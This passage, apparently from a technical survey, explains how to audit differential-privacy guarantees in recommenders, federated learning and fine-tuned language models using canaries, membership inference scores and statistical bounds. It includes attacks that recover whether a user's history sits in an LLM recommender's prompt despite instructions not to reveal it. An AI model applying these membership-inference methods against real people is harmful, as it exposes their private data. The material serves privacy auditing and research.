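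A user's own list combines the user's vector with the item vectors, so it can reveal a great deal about the user's ratings without violating joint differential privacy. Suppose the item vectors are public and fixed. No user can then affect anyone else's list, so the algorithm satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0. But if the system deletes a user's ratings, that user's own list may change completely. An audit based on this list could report the highest bound its sample size allows, but it would refute a guarantee about the user's own list, which joint differential privacy does not provide. An audit of joint differential privacy must therefore use other users' lists.

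The auditor can still use the canary's history in a query, but cannot use the output of the canary's own account. If a separate account supplies the same history in every run, and the system makes the list from that history and the item vectors, the list is post-processing of the item vectors. Some designs make the audit easier. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* releases the private item vectors publicly and gives each user a local recommender, so an auditor could examine the vectors directly.

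In some systems, users add noise to their own ratings before sending them, as in *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (2012). If the company never holds the true ratings, every recommendation list, including the user's own, is post-processing of the noisy ratings, so an auditor may use it. The auditor then has to use the coin flip to choose between two rating histories for the canary, because this kind of privacy hides what a user reported but not their participation.

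### A protocol for auditing lists

1. The auditor writes down the guarantee, including whether it is joint or standard, whether it protects a whole user or a single rating, and where the noise enters.
2. The auditor creates canary users with fixed histories and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the training data include that user.
3. The company trains the model and freezes it. If the system kept learning, the auditor's own queries could become training data.
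4. The auditor requests lists through probe accounts. Their histories, attributes, list length and pool of candidate items stay the same however the coins fall.
5. The auditor turns the lists into guesses by a rule fixed in advance or chosen on separate data, and converts the error rates into a bound.

An audit has to examine something computed after the noise is added. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) gives three options for where to add it: the training data, the training updates, or the finished recommendation lists. If only the lists are noisy, the weights have no guarantee, and a white-box audit would test the wrong claim. The same paper describes EANA, a training method whose guarantee holds only against an attacker who sees just the final model, so an auditor of EANA can't use the intermediate updates.

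Many services also keep a table of popular items calculated from users' data. If the claimed guarantee covers the whole service, the company has to recalculate this table in every run. If it covers only the model, every run should use the same table, or leakage from the table will count as leakage from the model.

An auditor can borrow statistical methods from *Canaries in the Bank*, although it audits a different kind of system. It fixes the decision threshold on a calibration split before the final evaluation. Each of its five canaries gets a 1% share of the permitted risk, divided equally among four confidence limits, although dividing by two is enough in any audit that uses both direct formulas. The audit also allows for the fact that an included user may not take part in training. The same issue arises in private matrix factorization when it samples a user's ratings. The auditor should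 count a canary as included whenever the coin flip selects it, even if training never uses it, because the guarantee applies to inclusion.

A canary who rates a single item uses little of the influence the algorithm permits. In private alternating least squares, a canary with k ratings, all at the clipping limits, shifts the noisy sums of ratings by √k times as much in total as a canary with one rating. With k = 50, one item carries about a seventh of the combined signal. An auditor who sees only ranked lists can recover more of that signal by having the canary rate many obscure items and counting how many of them appear in the probe accounts' lists.

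The protocol also works with a single training run if each canary user has a separate obscure item. With 1,000 canaries, half of them included, and the cut-off of 3.09 from the earlier example, about 69 of the included canaries' items would appear in the lists, and probably at most one of the others. If the attacker guesses "in" for 69 visible items and is right every time, the bound with δ = 0 is about 3.1. A list of ten has room for only ten canary items, so one item may push out another. The bound remains valid when this happens, but the auditor needs many probe accounts to keep the canaries from interfering with each other.

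A placebo run can reveal mistakes in the setup. The company trains a model without any of the canaries, while the auditor tosses the coins and sets up the accounts as if the audit were real. If the attacker still guesses the coin tosses better than chance would explain, information about them is leaking through something other than training.

### Histories in the prompt

Some recommenders use a large language model that reads users' histories in its prompt, so the company can add a user without retraining the model. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, study prompts with one to ten examples, each containing a user's history and the items recommended to that user. The attacker knows the victim's history and past recommendations, and tries to determine whether the victim's data is among the examples.

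In one attack, the attacker submits the victim's history as an ordinary request and counts how many of the victim's past recommendations come back. A model that has the victim's example in its prompt tends to repeat them. In the other attack, the attacker replaces some items in the history with very different ones and checks how much the recommendations change. If they hardly change, the attacker guesses that the original example is in the prompt. Replacing more items doesn't always help, perhaps because the model relies more on the new history.

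He and colleagues tested six open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. They report that the attacks generally remained effective when the prompt told the model not to reveal its examples and when a second model screened the lists. They searched for the best thresholds during the experiments, which may have made the attacks look somewhat stronger. They measured success by accuracy and ROC curves instead of ε.

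A privacy guarantee for training does not cover the user histories in the prompt, because the company adds them after training, without noise. Even a perfect attack on the prompt would not contradict the training guarantee. A company could also keep all user data out of training and still expose its users through the prompt.

An audit of the prompt treats the examples in it as the dataset and the recommended list as the output. The auditor keeps the weights and the query fixed, tosses a coin to decide whether the victim's example goes into the prompt, and records the list. Each trial takes one query instead of one training run, so the roughly 11,000 trials per group needed to certify an ε of 8 are feasible. The victim's ratings may already be in the model's training data, especially if they come from a public collection such as MovieLens, but this doesn't bias the audit because the weights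 are the same in both groups.

The company usually selects the examples from a database, for instance by finding users with similar profiles. If the claim concerns the database, the coin flip must determine whether the victim is in it, and the system must then select the examples as usual. The auditor should again look at other users' lists, since the service is meant to use a person's history to personalize their own list.

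Language-model recommenders can also leak the data they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this by training a reference model to imitate the target. Their attack combines the reference model's confidence, loss and internal values. They build the reference model with different procedures for members and non-members, so an auditor who adopts the method must test it on canaries whose membership was not used to build that model.

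### Published audits of private recommenders

No published audit seems to give a lower bound on ε, with a confidence level, for a recommender trained with differential privacy. *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) comes closest, but it audits models trained without differential privacy, and its attacker sees the probability the model assigns to each item instead of a ranked list.

The method trains about 500 models, each on a random half of the interactions between users and items. For each interaction, it compares the models trained on that interaction with those that weren't, and reports the highest value of ln(TPR/FPR) across thresholds. A user's score is the average over that user's interactions. In the experiments, these scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97.

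These scores are point estimates, and choosing the best threshold on the same models inflates them. With about 250 models on each side, the lowest nonzero FPR is 0.4%. For a single interaction, a score of 4.97 at that rate would rest on 144 true positives and one false positive. Clopper–Pearson limits reduce it to about 3.1 at 95% confidence, before any correction for the choice of threshold. The average score is also a poor measure of a user's overall risk because it describes a typical interaction rather than the entire history. *RecPS* shows that a user's risk is at most the sum of the interaction scores, but He and colleagues take the average to avoid overestimating the risk for users with long histories.

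The survey by He and colleagues repeats the score, with a small constant replacing the FPR when the FPR is zero. That constant can determine the score. With a TPR of 50%, no false positives and a constant of one in a million, the score is 13.1, no matter how few models the auditor trained. Using an upper confidence limit on the FPR would avoid this problem.

Chi and colleagues ran their reference-list attack on hybrid recommenders with differential privacy and report that the noise gave some protection but the attack stayed effective. According to the survey, in one experiment on a centralized recommender, attack success fell by 40% and recommendation quality by 90%. In a federated system, where the data stay on users' devices, noise reduced attack success by up to 67% and recommendation accuracy by 65%. These figures show how much a particular attack weakened, but they can't be converted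 into a bound on ε without the underlying error rates and the number of trials.

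## When the question is whether a user took part

Most people contribute more than one record. If someone has posted 64 reviews, a limit on what a model reveals about any single review doesn't show how much it reveals about the person. An auditor can test for user-level leakage by including or withholding everything one user contributed, as in the protocol for recommenders. The conversion from error rates to ε stays the same, but the resulting ε refers to a user-level guarantee instead of a record-level one.

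### User-level neighbours

Two datasets are user-level neighbours if adding or removing all of one user's records turns one into the other. In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) treat DP over such pairs as the standard meaning of differential privacy. In machine learning, though, a stated ε often covers only one record. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023) note in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* that the designers of many private learning algorithms implicitly assumed one example per user. Their paper uses a swap convention, in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one user's records with any others.

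Measuring privacy per user instead of per record can make a large difference. Suppose a shop publishes the number of reviews it holds, plus noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10. One review changes the count by 1, so the record-level ε is 0.1, and an attacker guessing whether a particular review was counted will be right no more than 52.5% of the time. A user with 64 reviews changes the count by 64, so the user-level ε for that user is 6.4. An attacker who knows how many reviews everyone else wrote can guess from the published number whether this user took part, and will be right 98% of the time.

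Facebook faced this choice when it released data on the web links its users had shared and clicked. It protected single actions, with a privacy parameter small enough to give 99% of users something close to a user-level guarantee. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom advised Facebook on the release, give the example of an ε of 0.001 per action, which is roughly a user-level ε of 1 for someone with 1,000 actions and 3 for someone with 3,000. Protecting single actions also doesn't hide whether somebody is an unusually heavy user.

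In practice, "user" usually means an account, so a person with two accounts has a guarantee of only 2ε under user-level privacy with parameter ε.

### Contribution caps

If users may contribute any number of records, a record-level guarantee doesn't imply any fixed user-level ε. Designers therefore cap contributions at some number k. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes two ways to limit a user's contribution when fine-tuning a language model. The program can keep at most k records from each user, run ordinary DP-SGD, and derive the user-level guarantee from the record-level one. Or it can average the gradients of a user's records, clip that average and add noise, which limits the user's influence directly.

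The cap can leak information too. Kifer and colleagues warn against setting it directly from the data, for example at the number of actions that 99% of users stay below. The designer should fix it in advance or estimate it with a method that is private at the user level. Percentiles are also easy to distort. If a company adds 99 million empty accounts to a database of one million real users, every real user moves into the top 1%, where a guarantee designed for the other 99% doesn't apply.

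An auditor should treat the cap as part of the program under test. Some canary users should have more than k records, so the program has to discard the excess. If the auditor trims the records first, they will miss any bug in the program's own trimming.

### Moving a bound between records and users

A record-level audit also gives a lower bound on the user-level ε if the canary record belongs to none of the other users in the dataset. The canary can then count as a user with one record, so the datasets with and without it are also user-level neighbours.

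This doesn't work if the auditor adds the canary to an existing account that has 50 other records. Under the add/remove convention, going from 50 records to 51 counts as two changes, removing one user and adding a different one. With δ = 0, a lower bound of 0.8 on the combined change gives a lower bound of only 0.4 on the user-level ε.

A user with one record isn't always a weak canary. If the program averages each user's gradients before clipping, 64 gradients of equal length at right angles to each other average to a gradient one-eighth as long, while a single record's gradient keeps its full length. If the program adds the gradients instead, a user with 64 records can have far more influence than a user with one.

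Converting a user-level bound to a record-level bound weakens it much more. As with several copies of one canary, the auditor has to divide by the number of records k, so when δ = 0, a user-level lower bound of ε implies a record-level lower bound of only ε/k. For a user with 64 records, a user-level bound of 3.2 becomes a record-level bound of 0.05.

The slack δ grows even faster. Removing the user's records one at a time takes k steps, and each step multiplies the slack from the steps before it by e^ε. Ghazi and colleagues state the general rule, known as group privacy. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records it is (ε′, δ′)-private with

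ε′ = kε and δ′ = δ · (e^{kε} − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The table applies this to a record-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 at δ = 10^−6.

| Records per user | User-level ε | User-level δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.000016 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 0.0057 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 |

At 100 records, the guarantee is nearly worthless. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* notes that tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD in particular.

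An auditor who wants a record-level bound from a user-level audit has to put both quantities into the direct formula and find the largest ε that violates

TPR ≤ e^{kε} · FPR + δ · (e^{kε} − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

If the canary in the earlier audit, which had a lower limit of 17.6% for the TPR and an upper limit of 1.83% for the FPR, had been a user with 64 records, the record-level bound would be 2.26/64, or 0.0353, with δ = 0. With δ = 10^−5 per record, it would be 0.0351. The slack from δ is about 0.24 percentage points, which hardly matters next to a TPR of 17.6% but would eliminate a bound that relied on a TPR of 0.2%.

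Dividing by k is always valid, but it may give a figure that is far too low when the canaries are ordinary people. Ghazi and colleagues studied data in which all records are independent draws from one distribution. Leaving out one user instead of another then typically changes the output by about √k times ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64 records, the factor is 8 instead of 64.

### One coin and one guess per user

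The one-run theorem also applies to users. Steinke and colleagues treat the training algorithm as a function of a list of coin flips. With δ = 0, they require only that changing the result of one flip alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The proof doesn't depend on how much data each flip controls. If each flip decides whether a whole user is included, the theorem uses the user-level ε to limit how accurately an attacker can guess which users were included. When δ is above zero, the m in the extra term is the number of canary users.

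The auditor must then also count one guess per user. Suppose there are 100 canary users with 50 records each, and the attacker guesses correctly for 80 of the users. At 95% confidence, this supports a lower bound of 0.96. An auditor who treats the 5,000 records as separate guesses would count 4,000 correct guesses and report a bound of 1.33. The accuracy is 80% either way, but the larger count makes the result look much more certain than it is.

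The proof reveals the coins one at a time and requires each coin to still be fair after the earlier ones are revealed. The mistake breaks this requirement, because once an auditor knows that a user's first record was in the training set, the auditor also knows that the other 49 were.

An auditor who counts records instead of users can often get a lower bound that is too high. Suppose an algorithm with a user-level ε of exactly 1 applies randomized response to each user's coin. At most 5% of audits will give a bound above 1 if the auditor counts users, but about 38% will if the auditor counts records.

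If the auditor tossed a separate coin for each record, they could legitimately count 5,000 guesses, but the bound would then apply to records. The auditor would learn little about whether a user took part, because nearly every user would have some records in the training set.

Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, offer another way to handle dependent results. They train many models, test for each of several canaries in every model, and measure how strongly the results are correlated. Their confidence intervals adapt to this correlation. If 50 tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as the average of 8.5 independent tests, and if the tests always agree, their average is only as precise as a single test.

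### Combining a user's records into one score

A user's records still help the attacker, because they can make the single guess about that user more accurate. The attacker may combine them in any way that doesn't use the coins, since this is post-processing. For text, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, average a log-likelihood ratio over the user's k documents:

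score(u) = (1/k) · Σ ln(p_model(x_i) / p_ref(x_i)).

Here p_model(x_i) is the probability that the trained model assigns to document x_i, and p_ref(x_i) is the probability from a reference model that was not trained on this user's data. The reference model corrects for documents that are easy for any model to predict. Averaging the scores works well when every document provides a little evidence. If the model memorized only one document, the highest score may be more informative.

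Averaging helps less than one might expect. Suppose one record separates members from non-members by d standard deviations, and the scores of a user's records have a pairwise correlation of ρ. The average over k records then separates them by

d · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With independent scores, 50 records give about seven times the separation of one. With any positive correlation, the separation can never exceed d/√ρ.

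In one experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, each "user" was a news website, and going from 1 to 50 documents raised the AUC from 62.0% to 68.1%. If the scores had been Gaussian and independent, 50 documents would have given an AUC of about 98%. A correlation of about 0.4 between the scores of documents from the same website would account for the difference. One likely source of this correlation is that some websites are more predictable than others, which affects all of their documents alike. A multi-run audit avoids this problem because it compares the same user's scores with and without that user's data in training.

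### Why a few canary users aren't enough

Even perfect guesses can't make up for a small number of users. The largest bounds that a one-run audit can certify at 95% confidence, with δ = 0, are:

| Canary users, all guessed correctly | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.81 |

Giving each user more records doesn't raise these limits. Certifying ε = 8 takes about 8,900 users, so at 64 records per user, the auditor would have to prepare roughly 570,000 records.

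Adding users can also increase interference between canaries. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm, IBIS, that optimizes the canaries while updating a single model, instead of training a new model after every change. IBIS found more detectable canaries than existing methods, with as little as a hundredth of the computation. The experiments were on individual samples, but whole users can interfere with each other in the same way.

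### Canary clients in federated learning

Early user-level audits came from federated learning, where each user's device, or client, trains on its own data and sends an update to a server. The server clips each update, sums them and adds noise. Because it clips each client's update as a whole, the privacy guarantee applies at the user level.

In *CANIFE*, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) imagined a rogue client that follows the protocol but chooses its own data. The client holds a single crafted record, called a canary. The attacker adjusts the canary's pixels or words until its gradient is at least as long as the clipping length and at right angles to the updates of simulated clients. The server then freezes the model and runs 100 trial rounds, each of which includes the rogue client with probability one-half. The attacker's score measures how far the noisy total of the clients' updates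 points in the direction of the canary's gradient.

Maddock and colleagues converted the results into an ε for one round. This was typically four to five times lower than the theoretical value. They then used a privacy accountant to combine the rounds. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the total was about 6 for a model with a proven ε of 50.

These figures are estimates, not audit bounds. Maddock and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest ε on the same scores, which pushes the estimate up. But the per-round estimate can't exceed 3.89 with 100 trials, which pushes it down when the true value is high. With Clopper–Pearson limits and 50 trials on each side, the ceiling would be about 2.6 at 95% confidence.

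*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for trial rounds. Each canary client sends a random direction as its update, scaled to the maximum length that clipping allows. In a model with millions of weights, these directions are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the other clients' updates. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. For canaries that took no part, the distribution of this cosine is known from theory. It is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of weights. The auditor fits another Gaussian to the cosines of the canaries that did take part and calculates ε from the two distributions.

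They tested the method on a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights, trained on posts by 341,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The table gives their estimates next to lower bounds at a nominal 95% confidence.

| Proven ε | Every update: lower bound | Every update: estimate | Final model: lower bound | Final model: estimate |
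|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 6.24 | 45,800 | 2.88 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 6.24 | 382 | 1.11 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 5.05 | 89.4 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 2.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Andrew and colleagues stress that the estimates are not formal bounds. The estimate of 382, for example, is higher than the proven limit of 300, so it can't be a valid lower bound. The values in the columns headed "lower bound" are more conservative, but calculating them requires assuming that 1,000 cosines from one training run are independent, which nobody had proved. These values also can't exceed 6.24, even when the attack separates the two groups perfectly.

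In the last row, the estimated ε is low even for an attacker who sees every update, but much of the gap between it and the proven ε comes from how the attack works. Each client takes part in only one of the 2,048 rounds. The proven ε holds even against an attacker who knows which one, while this attacker takes the highest score over all rounds. At that noise level, taking part shifts a canary's score by about 4.3 standard deviations of the noise in its round. The highest of 2,048 pure-noise scores is typically about 3.5 standard deviations, so the canary barely stands out.

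Andrew and colleagues also showed that CANIFE can underestimate the leakage. On Fashion-MNIST, CANIFE gave an average ε of 0.88, while their attack gave a lower bound of 1.82 and an estimate of 6.8. The proven ε was 34.5. CANIFE's figure may be lower partly because its clients must produce their updates from real records, while clients in the other attack can send any update. CANIFE's restriction is realistic if the devices run tamper-proof software.

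Andrew and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the correct ε, but only for a single noisy sum. The later Gaussian score model by Agrawal and colleagues covers many randomly sampled steps.

### The Private Evolution audit

*Canaries in the Bank*, published by researchers at Meta in September 2026, audits Private Evolution, a system that generates artificial text resembling users' private text without training a model on the private text. The server publishes a bank of 8,192 candidate texts. For each private record, the user's device votes for the five most similar candidates. The server receives only the vote totals, with noise added, then keeps the most popular candidates and generates new ones from them.

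The privacy guarantee covers whole users. Each device combines the votes for all its records into one list and scales it to a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. The noise on each candidate's total has a standard deviation of 0.1. A user can therefore shift the totals by at most one standard deviation of the noise, which corresponds to μ = 1. Each user takes part with 10% probability, and the resulting privacy claim for one round is ε = 1.695 at δ = 10^−5.

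The audit tests whether a server that follows the protocol can detect that a particular user, called the canary, took part. Each canary has 64 records. In the passive attack, the server leaves the bank of candidates unchanged. In the other attacks, it replaces 64 candidates with probes, which are texts meant to attract the canary's votes. Some probes are copies or paraphrases of a real user's records. Others are random strings, used when the canary is an artificial user whose records are also random strings. In the strongest paraphrase attack, the server picks paraphrases that attract many votes from the canary and few from other users.

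The audit ran a million trials with each canary and a million without it, which was feasible because a trial requires no training. For four of the eight attacks, the table gives the highest bound among five canaries. A language model wrote the plain bank from category labels alone and the matched bank from the labels and three public example texts. Yelp contains reviews, and Sentiment140 contains tweets.

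| Attack | Yelp, plain bank | Yelp, matched bank | Sentiment140, plain bank | Sentiment140, matched bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Exact copies | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Selected paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Selected random strings | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

The paper's main results cover only the plain bank, with passive bounds of 0.27 for Yelp and 0.25 for Sentiment140. The researchers conclude that natural text stays below 40% of the theoretical limit. But the highest natural-text bound with the plain bank is 0.68, just over 40% of the limit, and the matched bank raised it to 0.93, or 55%.

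Comparing these bounds with 1.695 also makes the leak look smaller than it may be. To demonstrate the full 1.695, an attacker would need a threshold with an FPR of about eight in a million, and a million trials can't measure such a rate precisely. Calculated with the audit's own confidence limits, the expected bound for even a perfectly detectable canary is only about 1.0, and the highest bound from five such canaries would be slightly higher. The random strings therefore reached roughly the highest bound this audit could have given, and the best paraphrase attack came close. With five million trials per side, the expected bound for a perfectly detectable canary would rise to about 1.25.

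The voting rule explains much of the difference between natural and random text. A canary with 64 records produces 320 votes. If they all go to different candidates, the vector of votes has a length of 0.056, just over half the limit of 0.1. If they fall evenly on 64 probes, the length is 0.125, which the device shrinks to 0.1. Other users also vote for candidates that resemble ordinary reviews, which hides the canary's votes, but hardly any of them vote for a random string.

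### Natural or artificial users

A user-level guarantee covers every user the system admits, including one whose reviews are random strings, so artificial users are the right choice for testing the guarantee or the code behind it. A low bound from natural users can't confirm the guarantee, because the auditor may have picked people who are hard to detect.

Tests with artificial users reveal less about how exposed real customers are. Measuring that requires natural users, but five chosen at random have only about a 5% chance of including anyone from the most exposed 1%. An auditor interested in vulnerable people could search for them in trial runs and then compute the bound on new runs, as with any other choice of canary.

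As a compromise, Kandpal and colleagues took real users and inserted a short phrase into all of each user's documents. On Reddit comments, a ten-token phrase raised their attack's AUC from 56% to 65%. The altered documents had gradients about as long as those of ordinary ones, so a filter based on gradient length would not have caught them. Real users can resemble these canaries, for example by ending every email with the same signature, so this test is more realistic than one that uses random strings. It is also more demanding than testing a random sample of users.

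Auditing natural users is also complicated because other people's data may contain the same information. If colleagues quote a user's emails, a model can learn the emails' content even when the auditor withholds that user's mailbox. The attacker will then find it harder to tell whether the user took part, and the bound will be low even though the model has learned what the user wrote. The bound is still valid. As Kifer and colleagues explain, differential privacy doesn't guarantee that information in many people's records will stay hidden.

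## Language models trained on users' text

Companies train language models on their customers' messages, reviews and emails, either when building a model from scratch (pretraining) or when adapting an existing one to a narrower task (fine-tuning). As before, the auditor can plant text, guess which texts were in the training data, and convert the guesses into a lower bound on leakage. But services differ in how much they reveal about the model's word probabilities, and this determines which scores the attacker can compute.

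### From token probabilities to plain text

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An auditor who can see the probabilities assigned to a canary's tokens adds up their negative logarithms to get the model's loss on the canary. As in user-level audits, the usual score compares this loss with the loss under a reference model, here the model before fine-tuning.

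The total mixes informative positions with uninformative ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each one, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score, called EZ, is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at four such positions are +1.2, +0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, the score is 1.7/0.4, or 4.25. On Wikipedia text and GPT-2, the attack had a TPR of 66.3% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack.

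Some services return only the few most probable tokens at each position. If the correct token is missing from the list, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. The auditor can fill in a fixed low value, or count how many of the canary's tokens appear in the list. Both scores are valid, but they miss many of the small increases that EZ relies on. A canary that ends in a very rare token works well with these services, because the token should appear in the list only if the model has memorized it. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, cite other researchers who recovered token probabilities from services that don't show them directly.

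If the service returns only text, the auditor can enter the beginning of a canary and sample continuations. A model that completes the canary with probability p does so at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 2% and N = 32, this is 48%. If training raises p from one in a billion to one in 100,000, an auditor who could see the probabilities would notice the change, but the completed canary would appear in 32 samples only 0.03% of the time.

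Giving credit for partial matches recovers some of this signal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) prompt a model with the first half of a text, usually 50 times. For each continuation, they compute the share of the real second half covered by word sequences, of at least a set length, that also occur in the continuation. They then combine these shares, for example by taking the highest. On the TÜLU models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, this coverage score identified fine-tuning data with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 when the model's loss was used as the score.

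These figures can't be converted into a bound on ε because the members and non-members came from different datasets. Such differences can change the score. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were newer Wikipedia articles and 0.55 when they were newer versions of the same articles. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models resist membership inference better, but on the first benchmark GPT-4o was easier to attack than the older GPT-3.5 models, which scored 0.65 to 0.68. An auditor who plants canaries at random can use the coverage score without this mismatch between members and non-members.

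### Canaries for language models

Developers who tested their own models often planted strings of random tokens and found little memorization. Panda and colleagues argue that this underestimates leakage, because some strings are much easier to detect than others. Their canaries consist of a prefix and a secret, which is usually a single token. They compared five ways to choose the secret:

- a random token
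- the rarest tokens in the training data ("unigram")
- a token that rarely follows the one before it ("bigram")
- the token that the model itself considers least likely
- a new token that appears nowhere else in training.

They fine-tuned ten models without differential privacy on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations, so that each canary came up about once in each model's training. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for five of them.

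| Model | Random | Unigram | Bigram | Least likely | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 6.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 46.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

The new token was the best choice for seven of the ten models but the worst for Llama, where a higher learning rate raised the new token's TPR to 54.6%. With about 500 non-members, an FPR of 1% means only five false positives, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

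Panda and colleagues then audited private fine-tuning with a claimed ε of 4. They used the one-run theorem with 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses, and the attacker saw only the final model's token probabilities. For GPT-2 small, the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, averaged over four settings, was 0.97 with new tokens, 0.54 with bigrams and 0.09 with random tokens. The highest single bound was 1.29, with bigrams. The highest with new tokens was 1.24, which corresponds to about 85 correct guesses out of 100.

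The conditions of this audit favoured the attacker. The model was trained on each canary about 100 times, and the bound fell to zero when that was cut to about once. It also fell to zero when the model was trained to predict the whole canary, as it would be in pretraining, instead of only the secret. The audit also used tokens that the company had added for it, which no customer can type. The audit is still valid because the guarantee covers any starting weights and any record, but a bound near 1 doesn't describe how exposed an ordinary message is.

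Hu and colleagues used the same kind of canary on GPT-2 models that they fine-tuned privately on emails from the energy company Enron. The bound was usually above 1 with full fine-tuning but often uninformative with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Panda and colleagues had found similar bounds for the two methods.

A canary can also be too strange for LoRA to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails. A version of the same model wrote their canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, so the canaries looked somewhat like emails but had odd wording. They were easier to detect than real emails, templates filled with invented personal details, or repeated bigrams. They were also easier to detect than random tokens,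 unless each canary appeared 30 times.

Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage with μ and report the highest value over many thresholds, so their figures are estimates rather than audit bounds. Their main experiments repeat each canary ten times, so they measure leakage from ten copies.

### When the company releases only synthetic text

A company may publish text generated by its fine-tuned model without releasing the model. If the prompts contain no private data, generating the text is post-processing of the model, so a lower bound on leakage computed from the text also holds for the fine-tuning.

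Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo* that text generated by a language model still leaks information about its training data, but that canaries designed for attacks on the model itself work less well for attacks on the generated text. A model that has memorized a random string is unlikely to generate anything like it when prompted for an ordinary email. Their canaries therefore begin like a real record and continue with less predictable text.

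One of their attacks fits a very simple language model to the published text by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a canary with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the score is

Σ ln((count of the pair cᵢ₋₁cᵢ + 1) / (count of cᵢ₋₁ + V)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A pair that occurs once instead of never adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the score.

Mitchell and colleagues replaced the pair counts with a second large model. They generated 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. A canary can slightly change the wording of many emails without appearing in any of them, and the second model picks up the combined effect of these changes. The attack was much stronger than pair counting and could reconstruct the endings of some canaries. Direct access to the fine-tuned model revealed considerably more.

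Repeating this audit correctly requires keeping the canaries out of the second training run. The paper's text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, but its pseudocode also adds the included canaries. Following the pseudocode literally would let the attack succeed even if the synthetic emails leaked nothing.

### Recognizing a user from new text

All these tests require the canary's exact text, but the user inference attack by Kandpal and colleagues needs only other writing by the person whose text may have been used for training. Someone who has received a few emails from a coworker could use them to test whether a model was trained on that coworker's mailbox.

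The ideal test would compare models trained with and without the user's data, but this takes too much compute for large models. Kandpal and colleagues ask the easier question of whether the user's texts look more like output from the fine-tuned model or from a reference model that never trained on that user's data. The averaged likelihood ratio from the previous section is the best test for this question, but not necessarily for whether the model was fine-tuned on the user's data.

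The attack works because fine-tuning teaches the model a user's vocabulary, topics and habits, and these also appear in texts outside the training data. Kandpal and colleagues analyse an idealized model that has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. If a user contributes a share α of the data, the average score for that user's new texts lies between

ln α + KL and α · χ².

The KL and χ² divergences are two standard measures of how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. The attack should therefore work best on people who contribute a lot of text or write distinctively.

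The experiments with GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, fit this pattern. The AUC was 88% for the 136 senders in the Enron emails, 66% for 2,839 news websites and 56% for 5,194 Reddit users. For artificial users based on news websites, limiting each user's contribution to five training documents instead of 100 lowered the AUC from 77% to nearly chance. Clipping gradients without adding noise had no effect on the AUC.

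Kandpal and colleagues also trained on the Enron emails with record-level DP at δ = 10^−6.

| Guarantee per email | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Loss on new emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 4.4% | 2.43 |
| ε = 32 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 2.67 |
| ε = 8 | 66.7% | 8.8% | 2.71 |
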